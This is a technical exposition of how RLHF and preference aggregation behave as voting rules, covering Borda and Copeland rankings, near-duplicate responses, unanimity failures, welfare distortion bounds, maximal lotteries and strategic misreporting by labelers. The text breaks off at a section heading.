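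Feffer and colleagues consider it unfair that a 30% minority wins fewer than 30% of disputes, because they think influence should be proportional to group size. But if each decision were made by majority vote, the minority would win none. Under averaging, the minority wins when its utility gap between the options is more than 7/3 times the majority's, which is exactly when its preferred option has the higher average utility. Someone whose goal is to maximize average utility therefore has no reason to object to the result. This defence requires the lengths of different people's utility vectors to be comparable, which choices alone can't establish. Feffer and colleagues count disputes won because choices show which option a person prefers, but not by how much.

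They then let the groups report false weights. A 30% minority can turn the merged vector at most arcsin(0.3/0.7), or 25.4°, away from whatever the majority reports. If the majority is honest, turning it that far raises the share of disputes the minority wins from 26% to 28% when the groups are 90° apart, and from 4% to 15% when they are 170° apart.

The majority can do much more. It can choose a report that puts the merged vector exactly on its own true weights, whatever the minority reports. So in any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium (a pair of definite reports that neither group would gain by changing), the majority wins every dispute. With the groups at 90°, the minority's equilibrium report happens to be its honest one, while the majority exaggerates by turning its report 25.4° away from the minority. The minority's share then drops from 26% to zero.

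For a 30% minority, such an equilibrium exists only if the groups are less than 154.6° apart. At larger angles, the minority can always gain by pulling the merged vector round to the other side. The majority then adjusts its report, and the two groups keep adjusting without ever settling. Feffer and colleagues prove that, in general, the angle must be below 180° minus arcsin(α/(1 − α)), where α is the minority's share of the population.

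These results assume that people report weights directly and know what the other group reports. Moral Machine visitors only answered dilemmas, and they didn't know the other group's answers. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members need no coordination, since they all want the same merged vector. But one visitor in 1.3 million can hardly move the mean, so few would bother to work out a misleading set of answers. Strategic misreporting is more realistic with a few dozen stakeholders who know each other's views.

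Two alternatives remove individuals' incentive to misreport. The first takes the median of each weight separately, but in the two-group model the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. The second uses the weights of one person drawn at random. This gives a 30% minority 30% of disputes on average, but the ethics of a whole fleet of cars then depend on who is drawn.

### Why one pooled reward ranks by Borda score

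RLHF usually doesn't model each annotator separately. To see which voting rule a pooled Bradley–Terry fit amounts to, suppose the reward model can give each option any score and every pair is compared equally often. Let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and r(x) the score of x, with β = 1.

At the best fit, a tiny change in any one score leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. For the score of x, this condition is

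sum over y of P(x, y) = sum over y of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

The left side is the average number of options that annotators rank below x, which is x's average Borda score. The right side is the number of wins the fitted scores predict for x.

If we count a comparison of x with itself as half a win on both sides of the equation, the right side becomes f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − r(y)))) over all the options y. Because f is the same for every option and increases with t, an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher fitted score, so the two orderings are identical. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace its central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

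The five stakeholders from the first section are an example. The best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for the shelter, 1.24 for the pantry and 0 for the programme. These scores imply that 58% of people prefer the shelter to the pantry, but only two of the five do. No single set of scores can match all three pairwise results. The best fit matches each option's total number of wins but gets the majority preference between the shelter and the pantry wrong.

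Some developers first replace the annotators' answers on each pair with the majority's answer, treating the minority's answers as noise. Every P(x, y) is then 1 or 0, and the left side of the equation counts the head-to-head contests that x wins. Ranking options by this count is Copeland's rule, which puts the pantry first. (Without a majority cycle, the best-fitting scores grow without limit unless training penalises large scores, but a small penalty doesn't change their order.) This routine cleaning step therefore changes the voting rule and, in this example, the winner. It also loses Borda count's stability under prediction errors and introduces the weakness of pairwise-majority consistent rules described in the previous section.

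### Why the result depends on which answers are compared

In practice, some pairs are compared more often than others, so a response's Borda score depends most on how it compares with the responses that appear most often in the data. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, the first two of which are sampled equally often. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences.

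They also estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each possible answer to 1,519 real questions from 19 Pew surveys, then tested whether different sampling could change the Borda ranking. It could for 306 questions (20%), including 136 where the top answer changed. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough. The exact figures are uncertain because they depend on utilities inferred from three political groups. But two developers with the same annotators could clearly end up with different rewards by generating different candidate responses.

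Near-duplicates are a common cause of uneven sampling, since a language model often produces the same answer in several wordings. Suppose annotators compare a detailed answer, a brief answer and a refusal. They prefer detailed to brief by 60 to 40, detailed to refusal by 70 to 30, and brief to refusal by 85 to 15. Then somebody adds a reworded refusal, which fares the same against the other answers and ties with the original:

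| | Average Borda score, three answers | With a reworded refusal | With each refusal counted half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 1.30 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| Brief answer | 1.25 | 2.10 | 1.25 |

The brief answer beats refusals by more, so each additional refusal helps it. With two refusals in the data, it overtakes the detailed answer.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) define a test for avoiding this. When somebody adds a response very close to an existing one, the two should receive nearly the same reward, and no other reward should change much. They prove that the standard fit fails this test. They fix this by giving less weight to candidate responses in crowded regions, as in the last column of the table. A candidate's weight is the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion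 to the product of its two candidates' weights. The weighted fit passes the test if annotators' preferences change smoothly from one response to the next. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the weighted fit significantly less than the standard one.

The drawback is that developers must decide which responses are close. Two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" may have nearly identical embeddings, and the method would then treat opposite advice as duplicates. An eccentric response far from all the others would get a large weight, because it is the nearest candidate to a large empty region. The weighted reward therefore depends on the embedding rather than on how many paraphrases the data contain.

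### How a shared reward can overrule everyone

When each option can have any score, the Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimous preferences, because an option that everyone ranks higher has a higher Borda score. Actual reward models instead compute scores from shared parameters so that they can generalise to new responses. This constraint is why a linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference, as the first section noted. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this reversal can happen with Bradley–Terry and most other convex losses.

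The points they used in their proof also make a simple example. Suppose each response has a length and an accuracy. Of the annotators, 80% value both equally, and 20% want short responses and don't care about accuracy. They compare three responses:

| Response | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks A first, B second and C third, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse, so 80% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives A the same lead over B as B has over C, 0.97. But A beats B on length alone, while B beats C on length and accuracy. The leads can be equal only if accuracy adds nothing, so the fitted weights are 0.97 for length and 0 for accuracy.

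Response D is slightly shorter and slightly more accurate than C, with a length of −0.05 and an accuracy of 0.1. Everyone prefers D to C, because the larger group gains more from accuracy than it loses from length, and the smaller group likes the brevity. But the reward model scores D at −0.05 and C at 0, so training would push the language model towards C.

Adding D to the training data may not fix the problem. If A and B also come in two nearly identical versions, the fitted weights become about 0.88 and 0.16, and D still scores below C. The fit has only two weights to adjust, and many disputed comparisons with large differences in length outweigh one unanimous comparison with a small difference.

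Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. Two features and three annotators are enough for a failure. The counterexamples get larger as the model becomes more flexible, and the construction for polynomials of degree 10 uses 112 responses. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and transformers of fixed size. The proofs do not show how often unanimity fails in practice.

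Hollender and Kraiczy argue that this failure matters even though a large crowd will seldom be unanimous, because the "voters" can also be written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each used to rank the responses. With only a few principles, unanimity is common, and a reward model that fails to respect it could give a higher score to a response that is worse by every principle its developers wrote down.

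### Repairs that restore unanimity

One fix is to replace the loss with a voting rule. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* adapts Copeland's rule to linear rewards. The algorithm builds a ranking from the top, each time adding the remaining option with the highest Copeland score among those that meet two conditions: a linear reward can still produce the ranking, and the option isn't placed above one that everybody prefers to it. The resulting ranking respects unanimity, and it matches the head-to-head majorities whenever they form a ranking that a linear reward can produce.

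According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), applying this rule to m options takes on the order of m² linear programs, each of which checks whether suitable weights exist. Forty options would therefore need about 1,600. The rule also fails separability, meaning that two groups whose separate votes give the same ranking may get a different one when they vote together. Because the rule follows majorities, errors in predicted preferences can reverse its results, just as they can with ordinary Copeland.

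*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026) presents an algorithm for fitting linear rewards that is closer to existing practice. It accepts incomplete rankings and majority cycles. On both synthetic and real data, it violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than linear Bradley–Terry did, but it does not rule out such violations.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss and change the data. They prove that a linear reward respects unanimity, even on responses outside the data, if the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and all have the same length. If the lengths vary, unanimity can fail even when all directions are equally covered.

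The Bradley–Terry loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), where z is the fitted score gap in favour of the response the annotator chose. This equals log(2 cosh(z/2)) − z/2. Averaged over all directions in this ideal dataset, the first term depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector, and the second is smallest when the vector points along the average of people's own vectors, each scaled to length 1. So the repaired fit gives the same direction as averaging individual models in the way Feffer and colleagues studied. In the example above, the weights for length and accuracy would be in the ratio 0.37 to 0.57, and D would score above C.

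The repaired fit therefore also treats minorities as the earlier table shows, and it can overrule a majority. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that a rule should follow the majority here. If two groups have different weights, a majority-following rule must use only the first group's weights when that group is 51% of the people, and only the second group's when the first falls to 49%, though a compromise might suit both better.

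Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss, but covering all directions is much harder. In an embedding with thousands of dimensions, real responses differ mostly in a few, such as text length and tone, and some directions may not correspond to any text a person could write. Developers can give more weight to rare directions, but the reward then depends heavily on a few comparisons.

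### Correcting for spread

A reward that respects unanimity and ignores duplicates can still favour the response with lower average utility. Suppose 70% of users prefer response A by 1 and 30% prefer response B by 3. Average utility favours B by 0.2. With β = 1, however, users choose A 53% of the time, because a person can choose B at most 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it. A reward fitted to the pooled choices therefore puts A ahead by 0.1. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for any RLHF algorithm, some population has average rewards arbitrarily far from the algorithm's output. The next section covers how much welfare can be lost this way.

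Shirali and colleagues propose a correction that uses the variance of people's utility gaps:

share choosing A ≈ F(average gap) + ½ · F″(average gap) · variance of the gap

Here F is the logistic curve and F″ is its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. Ordinary training keeps only the first term. Estimating the variance requires two answers from the same person, so developers can't apply the correction to anonymous data.

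They tested the correction in a simulation with three equally common types of user. The responses with the highest average utility lay at two separate points, each favoured by a different type. Standard training on the pooled comparisons favoured responses between those points. When they applied the correction at the strength given by the formula, the trained policy favoured the two best points. A stronger correction brought it even closer to the ideal.

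A stronger correction worked better than the theoretical one, which suggests that the formula leaves out important terms. The formula can fail when opinions are far apart. In the example above, where the average gap is −0.2 and the variance is 3.36, it predicts that 49% choose A instead of the actual 53%. A developer who knew the variance and used the formula to infer the average gap from the actual 53% would still wrongly conclude that A is better.

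### When merging is harmless

Merging is harmless if people share the same utilities and their answers differ only because of noise. The Bradley–Terry model is then correct, and with enough data the pooled fit recovers those utilities regardless of which responses developers sample. It is reasonable to assume that people differ only by noise on questions such as whether a summary is accurate, but not on questions about values.

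Merging also does little harm when people disagree mildly. If two groups' preferences are 30° apart, a 30% minority disagrees with the majority on one decision in six and gets its way in almost 30% of those cases. Averaging individual models is safer here than pooling comparisons, because it cannot overrule a unanimous preference and its result doesn't depend on which other options are on the list. If developers first put everyone's weights on a common scale, people who answer consistently no longer count for more.

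Developers who have individual models can check whether merging matters for their own decisions by running all the models on a sample of decisions and comparing the outcome with the merged model's choice. They can look separately at close votes and at each sizeable group. If mismatches are rare even in those cases, the merged model is an acceptable shortcut. The shortcut makes sense for a car that must decide in a fraction of a second. The food charity has a few dozen stakeholders and more time, so it can run every model.

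Developers who have only anonymous comparisons can't perform this check, because such data look the same whether the population is divided or undecided. They would need to collect at least some linked answers to know whether merging was safe.

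## Measuring how much welfare is lost

A method that learns only from comparisons can pick an option with lower average utility than another one available. Distortion measures how large this loss can be:

distortion = largest possible value of (average utility of the best option / average utility of the option the method picks)

The maximum covers every population that the assumptions allow. A distortion of 1 means the method always picks the best option, and a distortion of 4 means it may deliver only a quarter of the achievable welfare. If the method picks at random, the average in the denominator also covers its random choices.

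Early research on distortion assumed that voters rank options by their utilities without mistakes. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) gives a simple example in which fifty voters value option a at 1 and b at 0, and fifty value b at 100 and a at 0. The vote is tied, so a rule may elect a and lose 99% of the achievable welfare. If a's supporters cared less, the ratio of achievable to achieved welfare would be larger, so distortion has no upper limit.

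A common remedy is to assume that each person's utilities add up to 1. The limit on distortion then depends on the number of options, m. Under plurality, the winner has at least 1/m of the first places, and anyone who ranks it first values it at 1/m or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and since no option can average more than 1, the distortion is at most m². No deterministic rule has a worst-case distortion that grows more slowly than m², and even for randomized rules it grows at least as fast as √m.

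Borda count and the majority rules do worse. Suppose three voters each have a different first choice (A, B or C) and all rank D second. D beats each of the others by 2 to 1 and has the highest Borda score. If each voter values only their first choice, D is worth nothing to anybody, and the distortion is infinite.

### What noisy choices reveal

Real choices are less consistent than these rankings, and the inconsistency contains information about how strong each preference is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a voter who values only B has no preference between A and D and picks each half the time. With β = 5, the voter who values A picks it over D 99.3% of the time. A therefore wins 66% of its comparisons with D, although it lost 2 to 1 in the rankings.

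If the chance of choosing an option rose linearly with the utility gap, the share of people choosing it would reveal the average gap exactly. Halpern and colleagues show that with any other curve, these shares can fail to identify which option has the higher average utility, even when there are only two. The logistic curve is steep for small gaps and flattens out for large ones. At β = 5, a gap of 0.2 raises the chance of choosing the better option from 50% to 73%, and a gap five times as large raises it only to 99.3%. People with mild preferences therefore have more influence on the tally than they would if utilities were averaged directly.

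The table shows a population in which this hides a large difference.

| Share of people | Utility of A minus utility of B | Chance of choosing A | Contribution to A's tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.0 | 99.3% | 31.8% |
| 68% | −0.2 | 26.9% | 18.3% |

A wins 50.1% of comparisons, nearly a tie, but its average utility is higher by 0.32 × 1.0 − 0.68 × 0.2, or about 0.18. If the preferences are reversed, so that 32% of people prefer B by 1.0 and 68% prefer A by 0.2, the comparisons are again split almost evenly, but B's average utility is higher by about 0.18. (With 31.9% in place of 32%, both splits are exactly even.) Asking more people one question each would only confirm the tie.

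If the worse option for each person is worth 0, A averages 0.32 in the first population and B averages 0.136, so choosing B reduces average welfare by a factor of 2.4. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected reduction to a factor of 1.4 in either population. Random choice protects less as options are added, because it becomes less likely to pick the best one.

### The smallest loss any method can guarantee

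*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) turns this example into a lower bound. It assumes that utilities can be any number from 0 to 1 and that everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. In the construction, a small minority values one special option at 1 and everything else at 0. The majority values the special option at 0 and all the others at a small amount ε. The minority is just large enough for every comparison to split 50–50.

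The data then look the same whichever option is special. Whatever the method, at least one of the m options has a chance of at most 1/m of being picked, and that option could be the special one. With β = 5 and ε = 0.2, the loss is a factor of 2.1 with ten options and 2.3 with a hundred. As the number of options grows and ε shrinks, it approaches

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 or 5.0 at β = 10, even with unlimited people. This bound rises as choices become more reliable, because it is harder to infer how much people care from reliable choices. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might pick the worst possible option in 1% of comparisons with the best. That corresponds to a β of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

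When each person answers several questions, the bound still applies to any rule that gives an option that loses to every other option at most a 1/m chance of winning. Most familiar rules meet this condition. A method that uses the links between one person's answers could do better.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery reaches this bound. It picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it by majority on average. If one option beats every other head to head, the lottery always picks it. Otherwise it spreads its probability over several options. For example, suppose a pantry beats a shelter by 60 to 40, the shelter beats an after-school programme by 70 to 30, and the programme beats the pantry by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery picks the pantry with probability 4/7, the programme with 2/7 and the shelter with 1/7. Against the pantry, it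 loses by 20 points in the 1/7 of cases where it picks the shelter and wins by 10 points in the 2/7 where it picks the programme, so it breaks even on average. It also breaks even against the other two options.

The proof that a maximal lottery reaches the bound replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. At β = 5, the curve's steepest slope is 1.25 per unit of utility, and its average slope between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1 is 0.493. When a person prefers x, the curve lies below the steep line. When they prefer y, it lies below the shallow one. Since utilities are never negative, both cases fit into one inequality, and because it is linear, it survives averaging over people:

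share preferring x to y − 1/2 ≤ 1.25 · U(x) − 0.493 · U(y)

Here U is average utility. For other values of β, the two slopes are β/4 and (1 − e^(−β)) / (2(1 + e^(−β))). A maximal lottery wins at least half its comparisons with the best option, so the left side is at least zero when x is the lottery and y is the best option. The best option's average utility is therefore at most 1.25/0.493, or 2.53, times the lottery's, which equals the lower bound.

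Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the same idea to a language model's policy, the probabilities with which it gives each response. The goal is a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any rival policy. Developers approximate such a policy by training the model against versions of itself. A lottery changes little for a chatbot, which already samples its responses at random, but it may be harder to defend for an employee who has to explain to a shelter why it received no food.

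### Borda count and other rules

As the previous section explained, RLHF with one unrestricted score per option ranks options by Borda score, so it has the same welfare guarantee as Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that Borda count's distortion is at most the square of the maximal lottery's. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved that it is also at most twice the maximal lottery's, which is a lower limit once β exceeds about 3.8. The table uses whichever limit is lower.

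| β | Maximal lottery (the best possible guarantee) | Borda count, at least | Borda count, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 |

The "at least" column comes from a case where some options appear in far more comparisons than others. Alipour and Goyal point out that near-duplicate options have the same effect even when developers compare every pair equally often.

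They prove the same upper limit for Copeland, whose distortion is also close to β when β is large. Worst-case welfare therefore gives no reason to prefer average position to majority support, or the reverse. They also show that avoiding lotteries increases the worst-case loss. A deterministic rule that uses only who beats whom, or margins rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 for large β, compared with β/2 for a maximal lottery.

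Rules based on first choices do much worse. In an example with 100 responses, 98% of people value each of 99 near-duplicates at 1, and the other 2% value only the remaining response. With β = 5, that response gets about 1.2% of first choices and each duplicate gets just under 1%, so plurality picks a response worth 0.02 on average over one worth 0.98. Picking a random person's favourite, which the previous section mentioned as a defence against misreporting, can reduce average welfare by a factor close to the number of options when everyone has a different favourite but shares a second choice they like almost as much.

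### When training must stay near a reference model

The limit for Borda count assumes that training can move a model to the highest-scoring response. But RLHF usually penalises drift from a reference model, the version that training starts from. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with this penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

Their construction has three responses, such as a detailed answer, a brief answer and a joke. With β = 5, about 94% of people value the detailed answer at 1, the brief one at 0.2 and the joke at 0. The other 6% value only the joke. The brief answer is worth 0.19 on average and the joke 0.06, and people favour the brief answer in 69% of comparisons between the two.

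Suppose the comparison data come from a model that nearly always writes detailed answers. The brief answer beats the detailed one in 4.8% of comparisons, and the joke beats it in 6.9%, because the few people who like the joke like it strongly. If detailed answers appear more than about 18 times as often as each of the others, these results outweigh the rare direct comparisons between the joke and the brief answer, and the fitted reward ranks the joke higher. This ranking would do no harm if training could reach the detailed answer. But if the reference model almost never writes one, the penalty stops training from reaching it, and RLHF shifts the model towards jokes, which loses two-thirds of the achievable welfare.

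At β = 10, the same construction loses a factor of 220 in welfare, though detailed answers must then be about 3,100 times as common as the others. The example depends on this mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the reference model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the reference model supplies the responses people compare, as it may in practice.

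NLHF keeps its guarantee under the same restriction. Its policy must win at least half of comparisons, on average, against every policy that is equally close to the reference model, including the best of them, so the straight-line argument still applies. In this example, NLHF would choose the brief answer.

RLHF's distortion can also be unlimited at a fixed β for a different reason, even without a reference model, if developers choose the two responses in a pair together instead of independently. Suppose three equal groups all value response 1 at 0.333. Response 2 is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to the other two. Its average utility is lower, at 0.325, but at β = 5 it wins 50.9% of comparisons with response 1. Response 3 is worth 0 to one of the two groups that favoured response 2, and each of the other groups gains a little less than half of what that group loses. It narrowly beats response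 2. If the chain continues this way and people compare almost only neighbouring responses, the fitted reward rises at every step while average utility falls towards zero.

Gölz and colleagues see a practical risk for Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model and shows new and highly ranked models more often. They do not show that its ranking has gone wrong in this way.

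### Why one comparison per person can still be enough

These results and the theorem of Ge and colleagues, covered earlier, are both correct. They seem to conflict, since the theorem shows that one comparison per person identifies the option with the highest average utility, but they rest on different assumptions.

| | Some loss is unavoidable | The best option can be found |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | Any number from 0 to 1 for each option | A weighted sum of known features |
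| Strength of preference | Some people may hardly care about anything | Everyone's weights have the same overall length |
| Questions | Pairs from a fixed list of options | Differences in any direction in feature space |
| Answers | Noisy, with a known β | Always the preferred option, though the result extends to noise of a known form |

The fixed length of the weights matters most. It means that people with a weak preference about one feature must have a strong preference about another.

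The 50–50 example shows how this helps. Suppose A and B differ only by one unit of nearness. In the first population, 32% of people have weights of (1, 0) on nearness and need. The 68% who mildly prefer B have a weight of −0.2 on nearness, so their weight on need must be about 0.98 (or −0.98) for their weights to have length 1. In the mirror population, the weights are (−1, 0) and (0.2, 0.98). Asking about nearness alone gives 50–50 in both populations. Asking about an option that is better by 0.71 on both features gives 95% approval in the first population and 68% in the mirror one, so the developer can tell them apart.

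The method fails if the 68% really care little about anything. Their true weights might be (−0.2, 0), but if people always choose what they prefer, they will give the same answers as people with weights of (−1, 0). The method then treats their preferences as being as strong as everyone else's and picks B, although A has the higher average utility.

The developer can use noisy answers to get around this problem if utilities are linear and the developer can invent options. The logistic curve is almost straight for small gaps, so the developer can ask about two options that differ a tenth as much as A and B. In the first population, 32% then prefer the nearer option by 0.1 and 68% prefer the other by 0.02. The nearer option wins 52.2% of comparisons, compared with 47.8% in the mirror population. About 2,000 answers would be enough to distinguish either result from a tie. Such questions are easy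 to invent for the food charity but hard to invent for a chatbot.

### When the vote shares are estimates

A system built on inferred preferences also gets some vote shares wrong. Gölz and colleagues allow for this in their treatment of sampling error. If every estimated share is within e of the true one, the NLHF policy's average utility is at least

(best achievable average utility) / (distortion bound) − 4e/β

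With β = 5 and errors of up to five percentage points, the last term is 0.04. If the best option is worth 0.5, the guaranteed utility falls from 0.20 to 0.16. If the best option is worth only 0.1, the guarantee falls to zero. This step of the proof depends only on the size of the errors, so it also covers a model's prediction errors, even if everyone's model makes the same ones.

The estimates must measure how often people choose each option. Virtual democracy usually turns each person's model into a ranking, which removes the noise and with it the information about how strongly people prefer an option. In a population where 49% value A at 1 and B at 0, and 51% value B at 0.01 and A at 0, A wins 74% of people's actual comparisons when β = 5. Perfectly accurate predicted rankings give B a majority of 51 to 49, even though B is worth about a hundredth as much. Developers can avoid this by averaging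 the predicted choice probabilities. With enough answers per person, they can instead average the fitted utilities, as long as β is the same for everyone.

Flanigan and colleagues study a different kind of error, in voters' own judgement. In their model, people rank options by a mixture of their own utility and the average utility of everybody:

value of an option to a voter = (1 − γ) · own utility + γ · average utility

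The weight γ that people put on average utility measures their public spirit. In the example with utilities of 1 and 100, the average utility is 0.5 for a and 50 for b. If a's supporters put just over 2% of the weight on the average, they switch to b.

If at least half the voters rank one option above another, the second option's welfare can be at most 2(1 − γ)/γ + 1 times the first's, where γ is the lowest public spirit among the voters. This factor is 3 at γ = 0.5. A Copeland winner either beats the best option or beats another option that beats the best one, so its distortion is at most the square of this factor, regardless of the number of options. That bound is 9 at γ = 0.5 but 361 at γ = 0.1.

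Flanigan and colleagues prove that when voters misjudge what an option is worth to themselves or to others, the limits on welfare loss get worse gradually, by constant factors that depend on the size of the mistakes. Copeland's limit also holds, up to a constant factor, when almost half the voters have no public spirit. These results concern voters who misjudge utilities, not models that misjudge people. They suggest asking annotators which response would be better for everyone affected, though the answers would then no longer measure what each person wants for themselves.

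### How much weight to give worst cases

Distortion is calculated for the worst-case population, and real populations may be very different. For a tied vote at β = 5, the ratio is worst when almost everyone places little value on either option. For example, if 2.5% of people value A at 1 and the rest value B at 0.01, A's average utility is 2.5 times B's but only 0.015 higher.

Alipour and Goyal raise the related objection that voters respond to differences in utility, whereas distortion measures ratios. Two options worth 0.01 and 0.02 to everybody produce the same votes as two options worth 0.91 and 0.92. Choosing the worse option halves welfare in the first case and lowers it by about 1% in the second.

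Measuring the loss as a difference avoids this problem. At β = 5, an option that ties with the best one can fall short of it by at most 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1. The loss reaches this maximum when 42% of people prefer the best option by 1 and 58% prefer the other by 0.35. The same limit applies to a maximal lottery. A loss of 0.21 is still substantial, so the welfare loss does not come merely from dividing by small numbers.

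Developers can also ask how large the loss could be given the votes they have observed. Halpern and colleagues define distortion this way, taking the worst case only over populations that would produce those votes. With two options and β = 5, A certainly has the higher average utility if it wins more than about 63% of comparisons. At that threshold, the averages could be equal, with 74% of people preferring A by 0.35 and 26% preferring B by 1. The threshold is 50.5% at β = 1 and 74% at β = 10. If predicted shares may be off by five points, the developer should raise the threshold by five points. Many decisions will pass this test, and a second question per person is most useful for those that do not.

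All these figures assume that one person's scale from 0 to 1 means the same as another's. In the 50–50 example, the 68% choose B about 73% of the time. The calculation used a mild preference of 0.2 with β = 5, but a preference of 1 with β = 1 gives the same 73%. If those people care a great deal but are distracted, B has the higher average utility, by 0.36. More answers would not show which explanation is right, so the developer needs evidence from outside the choices, such as how much a family would go without if the food went elsewhere.

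## Guarding against strategic answers

The welfare bounds in the previous section assume honest answers, but people can sometimes get a better outcome by lying. In the first section's vote by five stakeholders, Borda count gives the shelter 7 points, the pantry 6 and the after-school programme 2. If two of the three pantry supporters falsely rank the programme above the shelter, the pantry wins with 6 points to the shelter's 5.

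In a virtual democracy, people can lie only in the answers that train their models. A false answer changes the person's predicted vote on every later decision, whereas a false ballot affects only one. For example, a volunteer with weights of −0.10 per minute of travel and 0.02 per percentage point of poverty would drive 6 extra minutes to reach an area with a poverty rate 30 points higher. To help a favourite recipient in a poor area, the volunteer could answer as if the second weight were 0.04. The model would then predict that they would accept 12 extra minutes for the same difference on every donation, and they might lose more from the lie than they gain. The model also limits which lies are possible. The shelter and its annex have nearly the same features, so hardly any set of answers could produce a model that ranks one at the top and the other at the bottom.

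### What the theorems rule out

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no reasonable voting rule avoids the problem entirely. If a rule always returns a single winner, at least three options can win, and voters may hold any ranking, then some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting unless the rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite. With only two options, the theorem doesn't apply, and a majority vote is strategyproof.

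Randomness helps only a little, because Gibbard later proved that every strategyproof random rule is a lottery over rules that depend on a single voter and rules that only choose between two fixed options. One example is picking a person at random and choosing their favourite option.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these theorems to RLHF. In its model, each of k labelers has a linear utility function, defined by a set of weights, and answers n fixed comparisons according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic labeler answers as if they had different weights. Each labeler's utility is the average value of the trained system's outputs under their true weights. A method is strategyproof if no labeler can raise their expected utility by using false weights, whatever the others answer. It is ε-strategyproof if a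 labeler can gain at most ε by doing so.

Methods that maximise average utility fail this test even with unlimited data. Suppose a volunteer cares only about nearness and a pantry worker only about need. One recipient scores 0.5 on both features, and another scores 0.75 on nearness and 0 on need. With honest answers, the first recipient wins by a total utility of 1 to 0.75. If the volunteer pretends to dislike need as much as they like nearness, the first recipient's apparent total falls to 0.5, so the second wins and the volunteer's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

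MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off labeler, has a similar weakness. The same lie makes the volunteer appear to get nothing from the first recipient, so the method searches for an outcome that is better for the volunteer.

### One labeler against everyone else

The damage from a lie can also far exceed the liar's benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with a construction that can be illustrated with eleven labelers whose weights may be at most 1. Ten labelers put a weight of 0.1 on accuracy and care about nothing else. The eleventh puts a weight of 1 on humour. Nobody cares about bullet points.

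| Response | Accuracy | Humour | Bullet points | True total utility | Total if the eleventh labeler lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The eleventh labeler claims to care only about bullet points, and to care as strongly as the limit allows. Response B then wins, and true total utility falls by 90%, although the labeler gains only 0.10 by lying. If B were less funny, the loss would be closer to 100%.

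This attack works because the honest labelers use only a tenth of the permitted strength. If developers scale everyone's weights to the same length, the ten honest labelers easily outvote the eleventh. But scaling doesn't stop the volunteer's lie in the earlier example, where the false weights still give the second recipient a lead of 0.53 to 0.50.

### The cost of full strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k stakeholders, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable welfare, or about 5% for 19 stakeholders. More data doesn't raise this limit.

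The proof turns an ordinary election into an RLHF problem. Each option gets its own feature, and each labeler values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must follow single labelers, choose between fixed pairs of options, or mix the two. A fixed pair does badly when nobody likes either option. Following one labeler does badly when, as in the previous section, people have different favourites but share a second choice. With k labelers, the chosen labeler's favourite has a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice has a total value of almost k.

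This is a worst case that occurs only when the options' values vary independently. Developers can do better if they restrict the decisions, or if they accept a method that leaves people a small incentive to lie.

### The median of fitted models

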